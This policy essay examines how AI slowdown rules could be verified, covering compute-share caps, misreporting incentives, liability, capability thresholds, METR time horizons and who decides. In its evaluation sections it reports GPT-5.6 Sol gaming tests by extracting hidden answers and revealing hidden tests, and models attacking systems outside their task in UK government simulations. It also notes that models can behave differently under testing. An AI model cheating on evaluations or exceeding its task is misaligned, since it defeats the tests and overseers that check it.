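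The numerator is the most difficult part because it depends on what each job is for. Dean and Larsen admit that it's "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. An engineer might use an internal coding agent to repair the billing system and then to speed up the training software, with the same model running on the same chips. A company may also decide months later to train on conversations it has already reported as ordinary customer service. It would then have to correct its old disclosures, much as ESMA corrected its dark-trading figures.

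Electrical signals picked up by outside sensors can distinguish training from inference, but they don't show the purpose of the work. Both training and inference include work that counts towards the cap and work that does not. For example, training a safeguard classifier does not count, while running a model to generate training data does.

Small changes in the sorting have large effects when the cap is tight. Suppose a company declares a share equal to the cap, but another 5% of all its compute is really capabilities work that it has put in the wrong category:

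| Cap and declared share | Actual share | Capabilities compute above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 71% | 8% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 15% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |

Under a 20% cap, a company that reclassifies 5% of its total compute can use 25% to improve AI, a quarter more than the rule allows. The same error would hardly matter for a company with no cap to meet.

### Drawing the line around capabilities work

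In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield try to write a usable definition and set three requirements for it. Cutting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, it must still work when companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that a very simple rule, counting everything an AI company does, would meet all three.

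Westover and Sheffield reject that rule because it would leave companies no compute for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their own definition allows exemptions but errs toward counting harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress. It works like a guard band and has a similar drawback. A safety project that also improves capabilities counts toward the cap, so a company may well drop it in favor of projects that only improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would remove the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if those exemptions prove hard to judge.

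A rule could instead set a minimum share of compute for serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner of the proposal from August, gives a temporary pause as its simplest option and suggests enforcing it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Inspectors could compare the customer figure with bills and usage records, without having to sort research projects by purpose. A minimum below 100% would not restrict how a company used the rest. If the minimum were the 51% in the example, the company could move all the compute for its safeguards and safety research into capabilities R&D and more than double the compute spent on it.

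### How much error an audit would leave

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compute allocation among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But Dean and Larsen argue that their own basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport.

The German banking data support this point, since the banks' default estimates were too low only where the estimates affected capital requirements. Companies that publish their compute allocation before any cap exists may likewise produce fairly honest figures, but those figures would then be weak evidence of how accurate reporting will be under a cap.

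With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen think the error could be limited to about 6%, even if companies have strong incentives to misreport. If this means 6% of all compute, a declared share of 20% could really be as high as 26%, which is 30% more capabilities work than the company reported. The European Commission also accepts a 30% relative error for training compute. To be sure that the true share was within a 20% cap, an auditor could accept only declarations up to 14%. The limit would be 9% for a 15% cap and 4% for a 10% cap. If the 6% instead refers to the declared share, a declared 20% could be at most 21.2%, and the guard band would be small.

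Either way, the estimate is the proposers' own, for an audit system that nobody has built. I expect the error from classifying projects to be harder to bound than the error from counting chips, because two careful auditors can agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about what a project is for.

### Who would be liable for a false figure

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. Companies could add the figure to it quickly, and a false figure may then fall under the state's penalties for false statements. But a company whose models all took less than 10^26 FLOP to train would not have to publish a framework.

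The penalties are also small compared with what a company could gain by misreporting. A company that spends $20 billion a year on compute might misreport 5% of it, or $1 billion worth. If that compute is worth even 10% more in research than in serving customers, the company gains $100 million a year. Even if the state treated each of the 26 fortnightly reports as a separate violation, detected every one and imposed the maximum penalty of $1 million each time, the company would pay only $26 million.

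Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosures into financial reports as soon as possible, or into a regulation with penalties large enough to deter violations. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar change in American securities law. After the dot-com boom, investigations and lawsuits over telecommunications companies' accounts moved attention from whether companies had followed the technical rules to whether their disclosures faithfully conveyed material information. The latter standard would suit a compute share, because a company could defend each classification on its own and still publish a misleading total.

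Securities law protects investors, however, so a false figure for the share of compute used to improve AI would matter only if it was important to them. It probably would be, since it indicates how much of a company's most expensive equipment is earning money. Public companies also report less often than every two weeks, and private companies have no such reports in which to include the figure.

Even with real liability, Dean and Larsen expect some risks to remain. Executives may lie, employees may mislead their own leaders, and a company may gradually classify its work in its own favour without anyone lying outright. But they think liability would make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves to avoid signing something false. These checks could also reduce honest mistakes, which fines alone do little to prevent.

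### Responses and rival proposals

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, was published a day after the proposal and discusses limits on compute and other inputs as a group. Leicht says these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. His main objection is that they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with limits on the rate of progress itself and safety standards that companies must meet before going further. His point about measurement holds for a company's total chip-hours but much less for the share used to improve capabilities.

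The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would shift compute only when a company crosses a threshold set for kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. The government would then encourage the company to move resources to uses such as serving customers and developing applications. This avoids slowing research that poses no such risk, but it requires identifying the risky kinds and measuring another quantity. Lifland notes that such rules could bind one company and not its competitor, or bind the same company one week and not the next.

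Slowing American companies could also help Chinese ones catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that restrictions on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further advance takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so giving up a large share of compute sets a company back less than proportionally.

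No AI company appears to have replied directly to Dean and Larsen by early December. The closest to support was Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion, which Leicht mentions, that Meta might move more of its compute from R&D to inference. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured other limits. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the speed limit to which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan later responded, and Sam Altman endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

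Eight days later Amodei outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline included evaluators embedded in the companies and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period is much easier to define than capabilities work. Lifland argues that it would still need verified compute records, because an inspector has to know that no internal job is running the restricted model and that the company has no other chips to run it on.

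## Capability thresholds judged by tests

Amodei's waiting period would apply only to models with increased capabilities, so somebody would have to decide which new models qualify. Training compute can serve as a first filter, but a model trained with less compute is sometimes more capable. AI companies therefore also write rules about what a model can do, in documents called safety frameworks. When a model crosses a capability threshold in such a framework, the company has promised to protect the model better against theft, add safeguards against misuse or, in the most serious cases, stop developing it.

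### Thresholds written in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas and sets two thresholds in each, called High and Critical. In shortened form they are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
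| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

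A model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

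Every decision under such a framework requires the developer to judge, from test scores and other evidence, whether a model has the capability that the threshold describes. The capability might be giving a novice meaningful help with a weapon, and the score that stands in for it might be the percentage of laboratory questions the model answers correctly. Checking a speed limit takes no such judgement, because the radar reading and the limit are both in kilometres per hour. A score of 80% on laboratory questions cannot be compared directly with "meaningful" help to a novice, because the test involves no novices.

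*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that the framework does not describe the tests in detail. OpenAI can therefore replace a test or change how it interprets a score without changing the threshold. This is useful because developers have to replace tests every few months as models outgrow them. But a reader with both the framework and the scores still can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

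### Perplexity as a possible unit

Operations can be counted the same way for every model and added up, but capabilities cannot. If one model is better at finding software flaws and another at planning experiments, someone has to decide how much each skill matters before either can be called more capable overall.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed a common measure anyway. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, based mainly on perplexity, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), is another way of expressing the pre-training loss that Anthropic's Kaplan criticised as a speed limit:

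perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The loss is the natural logarithm of this number, and lower is better for both.

Perplexity has an exact definition and, unlike a count of operations, reflects gains in training efficiency. But it depends on how each company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 200. If the first model's software cuts the passage into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0 and the perplexity is 2.72. If the second model's software cuts it into 250, the loss per token is 0.8 and the perplexity is 2.23. The second model looks better, though both predicted the passage equally well. Measuring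 the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi questions the tokens and the choice of data, and agrees with Kaplan's objection that the measure covers only pre-training. He reads OpenAI's published graph as showing that pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although post-training had made the newer model far more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts both objections, and notes that outsiders cannot verify the published values because they come from OpenAI's internal code. For now, perplexity is a declared quantity, and OpenAI has not proposed a value for any threshold.

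OpenAI also wants a cap on how far AI may surpass people, which society could raise as safety techniques improve. Common Dreams reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", which would also be a cap. Neither cap is defined by a number, and nobody can directly test whether an AI is too powerful to control without building the system the bill would prohibit.

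### Measuring capability in hours

The best-known attempt to express a model's abilities in an ordinary unit is the time horizon, from the nonprofit research group METR. The suite behind it contains 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take skilled people between a few minutes and more than a day. METR records how often a model completes each one, and fits a curve that relates the success rate to the time a person needs. A simple version of the curve is

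p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It is not the time the model spends working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. A model might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

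A rule based on time horizons would have to state the success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to the time a task takes a person. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, it completes 80% of 3-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours.

The estimates are imprecise even when nothing goes wrong. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Longer horizons are harder to estimate because there are few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

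### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), published on 26 June 2026, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other tasks, it submitted intermediate work with code that revealed the hidden tests.

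METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon with the attempts left out, and with the attempts counted as successes. Suppose a rule had set a trigger at a 50% horizon of 24 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
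| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Crossed |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Even so, each of the first two results would look fairly decisive on its own. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the first leaves about a 12% chance that the horizon is above 24 hours, and the second leaves about an 11% chance that it is below. Two inspectors with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the horizon exceeds 24 hours, with each almost 90% sure. The intervals do not account for the choice of scoring method, which matters more here than the sampling error.

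With a guard band that kept the risk of missing a crossing to 5%, an inspector would have to treat any reading above about 8 hours as over the limit. Sol is above that on all three counts, so it would have been judged over the limit. But the guard band would also catch models whose true horizon is 11 hours, less than half the limit.

Each of the three ways to score a cheating attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, because reading the answer does not show that the model can do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have done the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most at 24 hours. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so test writers can shift the result without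 meaning to.

METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, it still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The horizon was supposed to inform that judgement, but METR also had to judge how much to trust the horizon.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested than they do in ordinary use.

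### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI made such a judgement in the summer of 2026. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* had already explained that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

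On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The published evidence was as follows:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the test was too easy to find the model's limit, and the company worried that the model had seen the material in training.
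- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Experts then set it against a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

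This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the examples cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI wrote that it based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. Given the same results, another company could have required evidence from more systems before applying the Critical label.

The declaration is somewhat credible because it brought costs and restrictions on OpenAI. Under Townsend's model of audits, an authority can usually accept a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. But customers and investors also learn from a Critical label that the model is extremely capable, so OpenAI has something to gain from declaring it.

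The declaration did not stop development for long. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and in the same announcement it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI itself had decided which level the model reached, which safeguards that level required and whether it had them. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was also rewriting the framework.

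### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. If it had waited until it believed that Astra had crossed, the threshold would have required nothing for another 25 days. The first approach corresponds to guarded acceptance and the second to guarded rejection, but nobody can calculate the width of the guard band here.

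The stakes on each side can be put into a rough formula. Let C be the cost of precautions, H the damage from a severe attack and q the chance that a Critical model without safeguards leads to one. Precautions are worthwhile if the probability that the model is Critical exceeds

C / (q × H).

If the precautions cost $2 billion, the damage would be $200 billion and q is 5%, the probability has to be above 20%. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so $200 billion is at the low end.

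Suppose the evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of being Critical, and they have a test that 90% of Critical models would pass, along with 20% of the others. If the model passes, the probability rises to 33%, which is enough to justify the precautions even though the model is probably not Critical. If it fails, the probability falls to about 1.4%, which is still not zero. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would therefore cover every model OpenAI makes. The phrase works as a rule only if OpenAI also decides how small a probability it will ignore, and it has not published such a figure.

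Precautions burden other people too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, while a task running through the company's programming interface stops. Security teams who wanted Astra to find flaws in their own systems had to wait for access while OpenAI began with a small group of testers. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If a company treats every new model as High, the label no longer helps identify which models are dangerous.

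Waiting costs the developer less until something goes wrong, and then others bear most of the cost. In the example, if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from releasing a Critical model without safeguards is $1 billion. Spending $2 billion on precautions would then cost it more than it saved, even if the model were certain to be Critical. A company that considered only its own finances would wait for proof and have little reason to look for it.

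### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

The thresholds for AI self-improvement come closest to being numerical. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic tests for a sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. If AI tripled the pace of research at both companies, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, assuming both measured from the same starting point.

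Both tests are met late because they require the speed-up to last. A company that waits three months to be sure of a fivefold speed-up makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in fifteen months at the old pace, all before the duty begins. OpenAI's framework calls this a lagging indicator. A model can also reach Critical by becoming a superhuman research scientist, which would happen sooner but is also a judgement in words.

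The cause of a speed-up is also hard to establish. A company that doubles its chips and staff in a year will progress faster even without help from AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the company would have to estimate how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, but they no longer work without it.

Anthropic publishes a related figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. A company post of September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The share does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, doubling the pace would require a share of 50%. The real relationship is looser because Claude also helps with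 work it does not lead.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models rated the work. If they misclassified a tenth of the work Claude led and a tenth of the work it did not lead, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%. Having outside researchers rate a sample of the same work would show whether the errors were this large. Using one Claude model to check another would not reveal a bias shared by successive models.

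### Who sees the evidence and who decides

METR had unusually good access to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about internal risks. METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI decided how to classify the model and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would cover only confidentiality, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

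The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models before release, but the developer decides whether to release them. Its results can differ sharply from a company's own. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in an earlier cyber evaluation and watched whether models attacked surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the institute's simulations, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two tests ranked the models in opposite order, perhaps partly because the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of those it starts. The institute's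 findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

The United States has gone furthest in having the government, rather than the developer, decide whether a model is over a threshold. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, decides whether a model is over the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining "covered frontier model".

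Secret tests are harder to train for, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot aim just below it. But the public cannot check the tests or the decisions, and developers learn only what the agencies choose to share. Taking part is voluntary. A developer may ask for a determination and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. The order does not require a licence or give the government power to stop a release. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, regards the classified tests and the review period as substantial new machinery, and as this administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release.

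American states are turning to auditors, with audits beginning in Illinois in 2028 and a registry of auditors planned in California. An auditor who can see a company's internal records can check fairly easily whether it ran the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly. Repeating the tests takes more time and requires access to the model. Deciding whether the scores justify the company's conclusion is much harder, because the auditor has to weigh their own judgement against the company's. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but as long as companies write their own frameworks, they also choose the thresholds that auditors check.

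The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor and the committee would see the evidence, and the company would decide. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company backing out of such commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

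The proposals of late November would change who decides. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require tests and audits as well as the waiting period. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits, which the proposal does not specify, without a matching improvement in safeguards. Companies would remain liable for damage even if they had followed the rules, which would give them more reason to take precautions when a test was inconclusive.

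Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the outline to itself. Evaluators already work inside the company, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on later models. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. OpenAI's proposal of the same day did not specify who would enforce its thresholds or what role governments would play.
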